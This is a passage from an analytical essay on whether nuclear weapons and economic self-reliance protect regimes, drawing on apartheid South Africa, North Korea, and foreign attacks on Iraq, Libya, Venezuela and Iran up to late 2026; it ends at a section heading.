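The bombs were cheap. Stumpf puts their total cost below 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *PPNN Workshop, Zimbabwe, April 2-4, 1993* (1993) puts the cost at 700–800 million rand and the staff at about 400 at any one time.

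South Africa had less success making fuel for civilian reactors. The United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor in 1976, and later withheld enriched uranium for the Koeberg power station. South Africa built its own plant to supply Koeberg, but closed it in 1995 because the fuel cost too much to compete on the world market. Stumpf thinks the American cut-off backfired because the United States lost what little influence it had over the weapons programme.

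### Arms and oil made at home

The United Nations made its arms embargo on South Africa mandatory in 1977. By then Armscor, the state arms company, had spent years learning to build foreign designs. According to the CIA's *South Africa's Defense Industry* (1989), Armscor employed nearly 20,000 people, and its contractors perhaps 100,000 more. The country made almost all its own small arms and ammunition, and the long-range howitzers it had developed from foreign designs were among the best in the world.

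Larger weapons were much harder to replace. Nearly all of South Africa's combat aircraft, helicopters, tanks and submarines were foreign models that it had acquired before 1977 or had since upgraded with foreign help. Only five countries had built high-performance jet engines, and none of them wanted to be seen breaking the embargo. Apartheid also left the country short of skilled workers, because Black children received poor schooling. Armscor could rebuild old fighters but not enlarge the fleet. The CIA's *South Africa* (1990) lists 83 Mirage fighters in 1985 and 77 in 1989.

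The 1990 paper was more optimistic about Armscor than the earlier one, predicting a new generation of missiles, tanks and possibly fighters. It based this on Armscor's skill at obtaining foreign technology, mostly through links with Israel and France. Obtaining technology this way helped South Africa get round the embargo more than it made the country self-sufficient, and the government cancelled the new fighter in 1991.

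South Africa had almost no oil but a great deal of coal. Sasol, a state company founded in 1950, turned coal into gas and used a catalyst to turn the gas into liquid fuel, a method that German chemists had invented in the 1920s. *Between 'Artificial Economics' and the 'Discipline of the Market'* (Sparks, 2016) argues that state support kept the company in business. Motorists paid a special levy, tariffs protected Sasol's prices, and the government made foreign oil companies sell its petrol at their filling stations. When South Africa lost its main supplier of crude oil in the 1979 Iranian revolution, the government ordered a third plant almost immediately. Even so, Sasol supplied only about 30% of the country's petrol.

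The African National Congress's *Oil Fuels Apartheid* (1985) puts investment in these plants at more than $10 billion and the recurring cost of coping with the oil embargo at nearly $2 billion a year. The ANC, the main movement fighting apartheid, was campaigning for a tighter embargo and had reason to choose high figures. But President P.W. Botha admitted in 1986 that oil had cost the country 22 billion rand more than normal between 1973 and 1984. That extra cost is roughly thirty times the cost of the whole nuclear programme. Botha added that at times the country had only a week's supply of oil left.

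To guard against this, the government stored crude oil, some of it in mine shafts. *Oil Sales May Boost Rdp* (Payne, 1994) reports that the reserve reached about 150 million barrels around 1989. At the 1993 import rate, that would have lasted more than 16 months. The oil embargo made South Africa poorer but never halted its economy.

### Foreign banks and trade sanctions

Neither Armscor nor Sasol could replace foreign money, and projects like theirs had increased the need for it. According to the Overseas Development Institute, a British research organisation, state companies increasingly paid for expansion with foreign loans. Loans grew from 40% of South Africa's foreign liabilities in 1970 to over 70% in 1984. By 1985 the country owed about $23 billion, and nearly three quarters of its debt was due within a year.

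In July 1985, during a revolt in the Black townships, the American bank Chase Manhattan refused to renew its short-term loans. Other banks followed, and the rand fell sharply. The government then suspended repayment of about $14 billion. Four years later, Hirsch, in *The Origins and Implications of South Africa's Continuing Financial Crisis*, saw no sign of a return to normal. The first net inflow of capital since 1985 came in early 1991, according to Euromoney's *The great trek back to market*. In the meantime, South Africa had to export more than it imported to pay its creditors, which left less foreign currency for new machinery.

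The banks were mainly afraid of losing their money, but campaigners also put pressure on them. Multinational Monitor (1986) describes a New York City resolution to withdraw the city's investments from banks that lent to the South African government. American bank loans to the country fell from $4.6 billion to $3.4 billion in 18 months.

Trade sanctions soon followed. In October 1986 the US Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and banned imports of South African iron, steel, uranium, textiles and farm products. *The Impact of Economic Sanctions on South African Exports* (Evenett 2002) estimates how much such measures reduced the country's exports. It compares South Africa's sales to eight rich countries with those of 30 other middle-income exporters, using a gravity equation, which predicts trade from the size of two economies and the distance between them. If the equation predicts imports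 of *G* but a country buys (1 − *s*) × *G*, *s* is the share lost to sanctions and private boycotts.

The table shows how far imports from South Africa were above or below the predicted level, after Evenett removed the largest and smallest tenth of trade flows.

| Importer | 1978–1985 | 1986–1991 (sanctions) | 1992–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −22% | −33% | −44% |
| European Community | −39% | −27% | −22% |
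| Nordic countries | −37% | +3% | +3% |
| Japan | −14% | −7% | −6% |

Evenett concludes that American sanctions cut imports from South Africa by a third. This probably overstates their effect, because American imports were already 22% below the predicted level before 1986 and fell only about 15% from there. The American result also disappears if the extreme trade flows stay in the sample. The Nordic figures are hard to believe, because Sweden and Norway banned almost all trade with South Africa in 1987. The method may therefore miss some real effects.

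In a 1999 article that Evenett calls provocative, the economist Philip Levy went further and argued that governments' trade sanctions played only a trivial role in ending apartheid, since their economic effect was small and years passed before the regime changed. Levy gave more weight to the Black majority's political opposition, the inefficiency and growing cost of apartheid, and the fall of the Soviet Union. Reason's *Did Economic Sanctions Help End Apartheid in South Africa?* quotes another economist, Thomas Hazlett, who found that growth rose after the 1986 sanctions. Hazlett also estimated that local firms gained $5–10 billion by buying the assets of departing Western companies cheaply.

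Nelson Mandela, the ANC leader, disagreed. When *Time* magazine asked him in 1993 whether sanctions had hastened the end of apartheid, he replied that there was "no doubt", according to WHYY's *Mandela's South Africa makes case for potency of economic sanctions*. The CIA had taken a position between the two, that the threat of sanctions gave Botha an argument for reform but imposing them would probably slow reform by reducing the money for Black housing and education.

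Levy is probably right that the trade bans did little direct damage. The loss of foreign loans probably did more, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the domestic opposition Levy stressed, because the township revolt was one of the main reasons the banks left. Without new loans, the government had less money for both reform and repression.

### Workers, townships and white conscripts

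The regime depended on the labour of people it would not allow to vote. About nine tenths of gold mine workers were Black. Sasol's founders had counted on cheap Black labour to keep down the price of coal, but Sparks writes that labour costs in its mines rose by as much as 60% from the early 1970s.

After a wave of illegal strikes, the government legalised Black trade unions in 1979. In August 1987 about 300,000 miners stopped work for three weeks. The mining companies dismissed around 50,000 of them, and the union won little. That October, workers went on strike at Sasol's oldest plant and two related firms, which dismissed about 2,400 workers, according to a group that represents them. Employers could defeat individual strikes, but they could not run the mines, factories or fuel plants without Black workers. Automation might have weakened the leverage this gave them.

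In June 1976 police fired on schoolchildren protesting in Soweto, a Black township outside Johannesburg, and hundreds of people died in the revolt that followed. In a longer revolt that began in 1984, residents refused to pay rent, boycotted white-owned shops and drove out local officials. Botha declared a national state of emergency in June 1986, and the police detained more than 20,000 people within a year. By 1988 the government had regained control of most townships, so it was in no immediate danger of being overthrown. But it had not won the residents' consent, and another revolt could frighten lenders again.

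White support also became less reliable. White men had to do two years of military service, and from 1984 the army sent many of them into the townships. By the government's count, about 7,500 conscripts failed to report for duty in January 1985. In 1986 nearly twice as many people emigrated as arrived. These were small numbers in a white population of about five million, but many of the emigrants had skills the economy lacked.

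South Africa was also fighting in Angola and in Namibia, which it occupied. In 1988 Cuba moved well-equipped armoured and air forces close to the Namibian border. In a peace settlement that year, Cuba agreed to withdraw 50,000 troops from Angola, and South Africa agreed to let Namibia become independent. The CIA thought that South Africa's shortage of modern weapons, together with the war's rising expense and casualties, was a primary reason it accepted the settlement, so the arms embargo had evidently had some effect.

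Nuclear weapons were useless against most of these pressures. A bomb on Soweto would have endangered nearby Johannesburg and killed workers the economy needed. No nuclear threat could persuade a bank to renew a loan or a conscript to report for duty. The bombs had no value even in the border wars, according to the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023), which adds that de Klerk found the idea of using them against neighbouring countries appalling.

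### Why de Klerk negotiated and scrapped the bombs

De Klerk became president in 1989, as communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe. The National Party had long feared that majority rule would bring a Soviet-backed government to power, because the ANC received Soviet weapons and worked closely with the South African Communist Party. That fear faded because the ANC was losing its most powerful foreign supporter and the Communist Party was in disarray. The FW de Klerk Foundation writes that de Klerk expected never to have such a favourable opportunity to negotiate again. Namibia's fairly smooth move to independence also suggested that a deal with old enemies could work.

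The end of the Cold War made a settlement look less dangerous to the people who would have to give up power. Debts, strikes and anger in the townships still made one necessary. In February 1990 de Klerk legalised the ANC and the Communist Party and released Mandela after 27 years in prison.

That same month de Klerk gave written orders to destroy the bombs. He later explained that they had become unnecessary, with the Cubans leaving and the Soviet threat gone, and were an obstacle to better foreign relations. Technicians had essentially finished dismantling them by the end of June 1991. On 10 July South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the United States lifted its 1986 sanctions the same day. But American law had tied those sanctions to political reform, so disarmament alone would not have ended them.

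The speech does not mention another possible motive, keeping the bombs from a future ANC government. Official accounts are weak evidence on this point, because both de Klerk and Stumpf had reason to present disarmament as a responsible act. *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2001) draws on dozens of interviews with nuclear policymakers and examines how security, organisational politics and international pressure influenced the programme.

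### A settlement the ruling group could accept

The National Party negotiated for almost four years and obtained important guarantees. In March 1992 about 69% of white voters supported the talks. The interim constitution of 1993 protected property rights and promised cabinet posts to every party that won at least 5% of the seats. Civil servants kept their pensions, and people who had committed political crimes could hope for amnesty. The ANC won 63% of the vote in 1994 and the National Party 20%, which was enough to make de Klerk a deputy president. Still, around 14,000 people died in political conflict between 1990 and 1994.

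These terms limit what the case can show about nuclear weapons. A ruling group that expects to lose everything may accept nearly any risk to stay in power. National Party leaders could expect to keep their homes, savings and freedom, and a few kept government posts, so they had much less to gain from a desperate threat.

The arsenal was also small and secret, and South Africa had destroyed it almost three years before the election. South Africa is a poor test of whether nuclear weapons can prevent an invasion, because no foreign army tried to invade it. A regime whose leaders expected prison or death, and whose missiles could reach the countries putting pressure on it, might have held out for longer, but it would still have needed workers and foreign credit.

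## North Korea since 1991: nuclear arms, sanctions and dependence on imports

North Korea has tested its nuclear weapons openly, written them into law and built about ten times as many as South Africa, which made six simple bombs in secret and then gave them up. It also professes *juche*, usually translated as self-reliance. *Saving Socialism* (Young, 2026) dates the doctrine's main principles to 1967, when the country's founder, Kim Il Sung, called for economic self-sufficiency, political self-reliance and military independence. No existing state is closer to the kind of regime described in the argument for immunity, although North Korea has no AI-run economy and has never been self-sufficient.

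### Famine without revolt

The Soviet Union had been North Korea's largest trading partner, selling it oil and machinery on easy terms. In 1991 it began to demand hard currency, which North Korea lacked, and within about three years imports from Russia had fallen by about 90%. The loss of fuel did the most harm, because farms needed it for tractors and irrigation pumps, and industry needed it to make and deliver fertiliser. Harvests were already shrinking when floods struck in 1995. The state's rationing system broke down, and people turned to illegal markets, which the government reluctantly tolerated.

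Nobody knows how many people died. Young estimates nearly 600,000, while Byman and Lind (2010), in *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy*, put the number at more than a million. Other published estimates range from under 300,000 to more than three million. The population was about 22 million, so even 600,000 deaths would be almost 3% of it.

Many foreign officials expected the regime to fall. In 1997 the commander of American forces in Korea said the country would "disintegrate", and a panel of experts convened by the CIA predicted that it would last no more than five years. Some members of the Clinton administration had reportedly agreed in 1994 to give North Korea two nuclear power reactors because they thought the government would be gone before the reactors were due.

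Byman and Lind attribute the regime's survival to its control over people at home. The ruling party ran every organisation, down to the youth league, so hungry people had no independent group through which to organise. The regime kept its core supporters supplied, watched the army closely and obtained aid from foreign governments. According to BTI, a German index of political and economic change, it also often kept order through extreme violence, including public executions. Its survival was still not certain. The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens writes in Persuasion's *Why North Korea Survives* that Kim Jong Il, who succeeded his father in 1994, reportedly faced an attempted coup and several assassination attempts.

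North Korea's leaders failed to feed their cities, as the Soviet leadership had feared it would in 1991, but they stayed in power. This was nine years before they tested a nuclear weapon, so the bomb cannot explain how the regime survived its worst crisis.

### What the leadership learned from the Soviet collapse

In a study published in the *Texas National Security Review*, Young uses North Korean newspapers, books and speeches to reconstruct how the leadership explained the Soviet collapse. The leadership concluded that a country needed its own form of socialism instead of an imported one, that the army had to lead the revolution and stay loyal to the party, and that power had to pass within the Kim family so that no one like Gorbachev could inherit it.

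North Korean writers blamed selfish officials, disloyal intellectuals and above all foreign culture, and hardly mentioned economic failure. A 1999 state media article called corrupt foreign ideas "more dangerous than atomic bombs" and urged the country to put up a "mosquito net" against them. Another North Korean text argued that the Soviet army could not save socialism because it had been disarmed politically.

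The leadership also concluded that it could no longer rely on another country's nuclear weapons. State writers pointed to Yugoslavia, whose defences could not reach the NATO aircraft bombing it. Young argues that North Korea's nuclear programme was mainly economic until the 1980s, and that Gorbachev's reforms and the loss of Soviet protection turned it towards weapons. Other scholars think the leadership wanted a bomb much earlier. Around 1980, before Gorbachev took power, North Korea began building the reactor that produced its first plutonium, so the Soviet collapse may have strengthened an existing plan.

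A similar doubt applies to the family succession, which Kim Il Sung had settled long before 1991. As Young acknowledges, propagandists used the Soviet collapse to justify a choice already made. Public texts of this kind show what the regime wanted people to believe, and only indirectly what its leaders believed in private.

Still, North Korea's policies fit the texts. The regime used weapons against the threat of invasion and censorship against the threat of being outperformed. The second threat has become very large, with an income gap much wider than the one over which the Soviet elite lost faith. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's income per person in 2025 was 3.6% of the South's, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026).

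This weakens premise 4, which holds that a regime needs rapid growth to keep its elites loyal. Censorship only partly explains why senior North Koreans stay loyal, because they travel, trade and watch smuggled films. They also have more to lose than Soviet officials did. If the South absorbed the North, they would probably lose their posts to southerners, and some might face trial. South Africa's rulers obtained guarantees against such losses before they gave up power.

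### From one reactor to about 60 warheads

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 under Soviet pressure. When inspectors gained access in 1992, they found signs that it had secretly separated plutonium at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next year. In October 1994 it agreed to freeze the plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal broke down in 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, tested its first bomb in October 2006, and carried out its sixth and largest test in 2017.

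SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that North Korea had about 60 warheads in January 2026 and enough material for at least 90. The estimate has doubled since 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). In August 2026 President Donald Trump put the number of warheads at 57, and the next day South Korea's defence minister told parliament that the usual estimate was 80 to 120, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). The minister later explained that this range came from a private research institute, as Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reports.

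Deterrence depends more on how many warheads would survive an attack and reach a target. SIPRI lists four types of intercontinental missile but knows of no public evidence that North Korea has a working warhead for them. It also thinks none of the country's submarine-launched missiles are operational. The threat to South Korea and Japan is much more certain, because North Korea has more than 100 launchers for one type of medium-range missile alone. An attacker with an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 60 warheads would have less than a 5% chance of destroying them all.

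For more than thirty years, foreign governments have used threats, sanctions and offers of aid to try to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Cole (2026), in *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening*, reports that the United States still refuses any concession without full disarmament. Edward Howell, an expert Cole interviewed, thinks that Kim Jong Un, the current ruler, will talk only if Washington accepts North Korea as a nuclear state. In November 2026 Kim ignored Trump's offer to meet and days later called for more nuclear weapons, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). Trump raised the idea of a meeting again on 4 December, according to The Korea Herald's *Trump again hints at possibility of meeting N. Korean leader* (2026).

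### Why nobody attacked in time

The United States came closest to attacking in June 1994, when it planned to bomb Yongbyon. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border and within range of North Korean artillery. American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound about 490,000 South Korean and 52,000 American troops in its first 90 days.

*Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (Park and Kidron, 2026) describes how South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, summoned the American ambassador and pleaded with President Bill Clinton to call off the strike. In a memoir, Kim took credit for preventing a war. Fourteen years after the crisis, he privately told an American diplomat that he regretted doing so. Kim may have exaggerated his influence, because former president Jimmy Carter was in North Korea that month, negotiating the offer that led to the freeze.

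Park and Kidron contrast South Korea with Israel, which used force against nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran and accepted the risk of retaliation. They conclude that the decisive difference was South Korea's refusal to accept the losses of a war. But those losses would also have been unusually high. Close to half of South Koreans lived in and around Seoul, and neither Iraq nor Syria could threaten so many Israelis at such short notice. A bolder South Korean government might also have decided against using force.

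China was another reason for caution. It had fought for North Korea in the 1950s and had promised in a 1961 treaty to defend it. Timing also helped the regime. By 1994 American intelligence thought that North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, which a raid on Yongbyon could have missed. When North Korea restarted the programme in early 2003, the United States was about to invade Iraq.

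North Korea avoided invasion for the 53 years between the end of the Korean War and its first nuclear test. Its artillery and its powerful neighbour, China, already meant that an attacker would risk heavy losses, so it is hard to say how much nuclear weapons have added. They probably matter most as a backup, because they would keep the regime dangerous to attack even if an enemy learned to disable the artillery quickly or China lost interest in protecting it.

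In September 2022 North Korea passed a law requiring an immediate and automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law is intended to deter an enemy from striking the leadership in the hope of killing Kim Jong Un before he could order retaliation. A raid like the one that removed Tarsia's president could therefore start a nuclear war. But the law doesn't specify who or what would launch the missiles. Officers might refuse to launch them once Kim was dead, and missiles that could launch without a new order might be set off by a broken radio link or a false report of an attack.

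### How self-reliant the economy is

The table's trade figures for 2020 and 2021 come from BTI. Those for the other years come from KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, as reported in Sputnik's *朝鲜去年对华贸易占比高达98.2%* (2026).

| Year | Recorded trade | Change since 2019 | Main circumstance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.24 billion | – | Border open, strict UN sanctions |
| 2020 | $0.86 billion | −73% | North Korea closes its border in January because of COVID-19 |
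| 2021 | $0.71 billion | −78% | Border still closed |
| 2024 | $2.70 billion | −17% | Trade recovering |
| 2025 | $3.13 billion | −4% | Trade with China up 16% in a year |

China accounted for 98.2% of North Korea's reported foreign trade in 2025. *W 2025 r. handel zagraniczny Korei Płn. wzrósł o 16 proc* (Nasz Dziennik, 2026) lists Vietnam as the second-largest partner, so the figures must leave out most trade with Russia. They also exclude smuggling. *North Korea-China trade soared to $300M last month ahead of bridge opening* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that trade between the two countries reached $299 million in September 2026, as they prepared to open their largest border bridge.

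The border closure came close to an experiment in autarky. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's output fell by 4.5% in 2020 and another 0.1% in 2021, a loss similar to the one Jefferson's embargo caused. Recorded imports are now worth about 8% of national income. With a trade elasticity of 5, the simple formula for losses from autarky predicts a fall of less than 2% even if all these imports stopped. The larger fall is consistent with some imports being hard to replace, although typhoons and pandemic restrictions also hurt the economy in 2020. All estimates of the North's output are rough because its government publishes no statistics.

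The closure also made political control easier. The government built new fences and guard posts along the Chinese border, and defections to the South almost stopped. The regime apparently thought these advantages, along with protection from the virus, were worth making the population poorer.

North Korea probably never went without foreign oil, however. It has plenty of coal but no significant oil production, and China supplies it with crude through a pipeline but leaves these shipments out of its customs figures. South Korean intelligence believes that the North's refined oil imports in 2025 were more than seven times the UN limit of 500,000 barrels, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). South Korea would use that amount, more than 3.5 million barrels, in less than two days, but the North's army, tractors and lorries could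 hardly run without it.

North Korea depends less on imported food than on imported fuel, but it has long needed both. Much of the country is mountainous, and most estimates put the grain harvest well short of what people need, even in ordinary years. Fuel and fertiliser shortages reduce the harvest further, so an oil embargo would soon affect the food supply.

### How it pays for imports

North Korea exported $1.77 billion of goods in 2017. UN sanctions cut that to $243 million in 2018, and by 2025 exports were still only $469 million, against imports of $2.66 billion. Almost half of these exports fell into a category that includes wigs, false eyelashes and processed feathers. The same category is among the five largest imports, so even the country's main legal export seems to rely on foreign materials.

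The regime covers the gap partly by breaking sanctions. According to the same South Korean intelligence assessment, it sold about 1.5 million tons of coal abroad in 2025, some of it falsely labelled as Russian. It also earns money from workers it sends to other countries. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (2026), in *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, combines evidence about these workers from eleven governments, which sent advance warnings to 35 countries.

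Theft has brought in larger sums. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts thefts since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. Most of the 2026 total came from one theft in October from the exchange Binance, which the FBI blames on North Korea. Reddy (2026), in *FBI confirms North Korea behind record $6.36B Binance crypto heist*, describes it as the largest on record. The stolen money was worth more than twice the country's recorded imports for 2025, but North Korea may not be able to spend all of it. By November American officials had court permission to seize over $1.2 billion, according to Reddy (2026), in *US moves to disrupt North Korean crypto theft*.

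Since September 2023 North Korea has also sold Russia large quantities of artillery shells and hundreds of short-range missiles for the war in Ukraine, and it later sent about 15,000 troops. In return it has received drone and missile technology and, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025*, money, food and energy. These sales helped the economy grow by more than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025 and pass its 2017 level. Greitens points out that income from hacking and arms sales goes straight to the leadership, which can use it to reward loyal supporters. But this income depends on hackers being able to rob foreign exchanges and on a foreign war creating demand for North Korean arms.

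### Protection by weapons or by neighbours

North Korea's rulers have outlasted a famine, broad sanctions and nearly two years with hardly any recorded trade, and nobody has invaded. This may suggest that a regime can survive poverty and isolation behind a strong deterrent. If they could do this with a small, backward economy, a regime with productive AI and robots should find it easier. But the deterrent that protected them during the famine was mostly conventional, and they were never completely isolated, since foreign governments sent large amounts of food even in the 1990s.

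The other reading is that the regime survives only because its neighbours prefer it to the alternatives. China does not want millions of refugees, a war on its border or American troops in a reunified Korea. It supported UN sanctions but kept supplying oil, and its president, Xi Jinping, visited Pyongyang in June 2026. On this view, *juche* is possible only because China pays for part of it. South Korea fears a war and the cost of rebuilding the North.

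The second reading explains the economy better, but "only" is too strong. The regime's police methods and its officers' loyalty did not come from China, and without them Chinese aid might have gone to a different government. The readings also overlap, because nuclear weapons make the neighbours more afraid of a collapse, in which rival generals might fight over some 60 warheads. That fear gives China a reason to keep supplying the oil that North Korea cannot produce.

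A complete and lasting oil cut-off would be the best test of how much the regime depends on China, but China has never tried one. In 2003 China reportedly closed its oil pipeline to North Korea for three days, and North Korea soon agreed to talks in Beijing. So the regime will make some concessions to keep its fuel, but it is unknown whether it would give up its weapons or lose power if the fuel stopped.

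## Attacks on regimes without nuclear weapons, 2003 to 2026

In January 2002 President George W. Bush called Iraq, Iran and North Korea an "axis of evil". The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and no foreign power has attacked it since. Many officials and commentators have concluded that only nuclear weapons can protect a regime from a powerful enemy.

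Libya in 2011 and Venezuela in 2026 also had no nuclear weapons when foreign forces attacked them. The regimes in Iraq and Libya fell, while those in Venezuela and Iran lost their rulers but stayed in power.

| Case | Nuclear status | Type of attack | Fate of the ruler | Fate of the regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | Programme ended in 1991 | Ground invasion with air support | Saddam Hussein hid until US troops caught him in December; Iraq hanged him in 2006 | Ended within weeks |
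| Libya, 2011 | Gave up an early programme in 2003 | NATO air strikes in support of armed rebels | Rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi in October | Ended |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | No weapons programme | Air strikes and a commando raid | US forces seized Nicolás Maduro | Survived the raid under his vice-president |
| Iran, June 2025 | Enriching uranium, no bomb | Israeli and US air strikes | Ali Khamenei survived | Survived |
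| Iran, from 28 February 2026 | Damaged programme, no bomb | US and Israeli air strikes, then a US naval blockade | Israel killed Khamenei on the first day | Still in power in early December 2026 |

### Iraq and Libya

The Bush administration said that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and reviving its nuclear programme. American inspectors later found that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The war began on 20 March 2003 with an attempt to kill Saddam by bombing a farm near Baghdad, but he wasn't there. By 9 April American troops controlled the centre of the capital. In May, while Saddam was still free, the occupation authority dismantled his regime by banning the ruling Baath party and dissolving the army.

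The United States conquered Iraq but did not get the government it wanted. Sectarian militias and later the Islamic State group filled the gap the Iraqi army had left, and Iran gained great influence over the new government, as Mississippi Free Press recounts.

Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme in December 2003, in return for better relations with the West. It had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from a Pakistani smuggling network, but much of the equipment was still in crates. A revolt began in February 2011, and by mid-March Gaddafi's forces had reached the edge of Benghazi, the main rebel city. French, British and American aircraft then attacked his troops. The rebels took Tripoli in August and killed Gaddafi two months later.

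Kelly Grieco, writing for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, points out that NATO's aircraft did not win this war alone, because organised rebels on the ground exploited the damage from the air strikes. The rebels also needed the aircraft, and would probably have lost Benghazi without them.

North Korea's foreign ministry said within days of the first strikes that the 2003 deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. A bomb might have kept NATO out. But Libya may not have been able to build one by 2011, and a bomb would not have stopped Libyans from rebelling.

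### Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, American aircraft struck targets around Caracas while commandos seized Maduro and flew him to the United States to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over within days. The raid resembled the fictional one in Tarsia, where the remaining generals replaced their abducted president by noon.

Venezuela differed in an important way, because the United States gained influence over the government without overthrowing it. Takeyh (2026), in *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy*, describes Maduro's replacement as compliant. Venezuela's remaining leaders could keep their posts by cooperating, so they had much less to lose by giving in than by stepping down. Takeyh suggests that President Donald Trump may have expected the same in Iran, with pragmatists taking over after Khamenei's death and surrendering the nuclear programme.

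### The two attacks on Iran

Iran's regime, the Islamic Republic, has an elected president and parliament, but a cleric called the supreme leader has the final say. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force separate from the regular army, protects the regime and controls much of the economy.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, a day after the International Atomic Energy Agency declared Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations. Israel controlled the sky over Tehran in less than 48 hours and killed more than 20 senior officials, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Why Regime Change in Iran Cannot be Imposed*. It also bombed the headquarters of state television, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu urged Iranians to fight for their freedom. According to the Stimson Center, the public responded mainly with fear and did not rise up.

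On 21 June American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The Trump administration said the damage was severe, but the IAEA thought the strikes had delayed the programme by only a few months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026). A ceasefire followed two days later.

The regime was soon in more danger at home. The currency collapsed in December, and huge protests spread across the country. Security forces killed more than 6,000 people while suppressing the protests, according to estimates cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. Takeyh writes that many people in Washington and Israel thought one more push would bring the government down.

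The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of more than 11,000 by 28 March. An Israeli strike killed Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989, on the first day. Israel killed dozens of other military and political leaders during the campaign. Trump told Iranians to take over their government.

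Eight days after Khamenei's death, a council of clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. The new leader had reportedly suffered severe injuries in the strike that killed his father. By September he had not released a recording or appeared in public, even at his father's funeral, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026). He reportedly sent handwritten orders by courier. The government still kept fighting and negotiating, so it evidently did not need a visible ruler.

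The war did change who held power. Most analysts quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran's leadership emerges from war battered and transformed* (2026) consider the Revolutionary Guards dominant and Mojtaba Khamenei their figurehead. Abbas Milani, a historian of Iran at Stanford, calls the country a military dictatorship. A complete takeover by the Guards might count as a new regime under Geddes and colleagues' definition, because it would change who can belong to the leadership. Such a takeover had not clearly happened by late 2026, because the Guards were already the strongest group before the war and clerics still formally chose the supreme leader from among themselves.

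### Why the regime outlived its ruler

Robert Pape, a political scientist who has studied air power for three decades, said in March that states had been trying to topple regimes from the air for over a century and "it has never worked", according to CBS News' *Airstrikes alone unlikely to result in regime change in Iran, expert warns*. Serbia is a partial exception. NATO's 78 days of bombing in 1999 may have weakened Slobodan Milošević, but he stayed in power until Serbs forced him out the next year through an election and mass protests.

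Bombs can destroy barracks and kill officials, but replacing a regime also requires people to occupy the ministries, police the streets and get soldiers to follow new orders. An invading army did this in Iraq and rebels did it in Libya, but nobody was in a position to do it in Iran. The United States sent no army to occupy the country, which has about 90 million people and almost four times Iraq's area. The Congressional Research Service saw no organised, broad-based opposition that clearly threatened the regime, and no widespread protests during the war. The people most likely to revolt had seen the security forces kill thousands of protesters weeks earlier, and they also had to shelter from air strikes.

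Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (2026) proposes three conditions under which killing a ruler can end a regime. The ruler must personally hold the system together, the people with guns and money must be losing their commitment to it, and the regime must have no tested way to choose a successor. Severe military pressure and a group ready to seize power make collapse more likely. The article's one clear example is Nazi Germany, where resistance collapsed soon after Hitler's suicide. This is weak evidence that killing a leader ends a regime, because Soviet troops were already in central Berlin.

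Iran met none of the three conditions. Its clerics had replaced a supreme leader before, in 1989. If the regime fell, senior Guards officers stood to lose their power, their wealth and perhaps their lives. Iran had also studied Saddam's defeat. In 2005 the Guards adopted a plan called mosaic defence, and in 2008 they reorganised into 31 provincial commands, each with its own intelligence and supplies and the authority to act if it lost contact with Tehran. But local commanders who have become used to acting alone may later resist a return to central control.

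Confused aims may also have helped the regime. *Killing the Leader, Not the Regime* (Rajan 2026) describes how American objectives shifted among Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles and the liberation of its people. Israel's strikes focused more on the leadership and the internal security forces. The war is therefore a good test of whether killing leaders and bombing police stations can end a regime, but it reveals little about what a full American invasion would have done.

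Iran's regime could still fall. Takeyh considers another uprising certain and thinks it may have a better chance than the last one, because foreign strikes have damaged the security forces. *The War Iran Won, and the Country It May Still Lose*, from the Middle East Institute, NUS, predicts that the regime will spend its limited money on weapons before homes, hospitals and electricity, which would add to the anger that existed before the war.

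### Missiles, drones and the Strait of Hormuz

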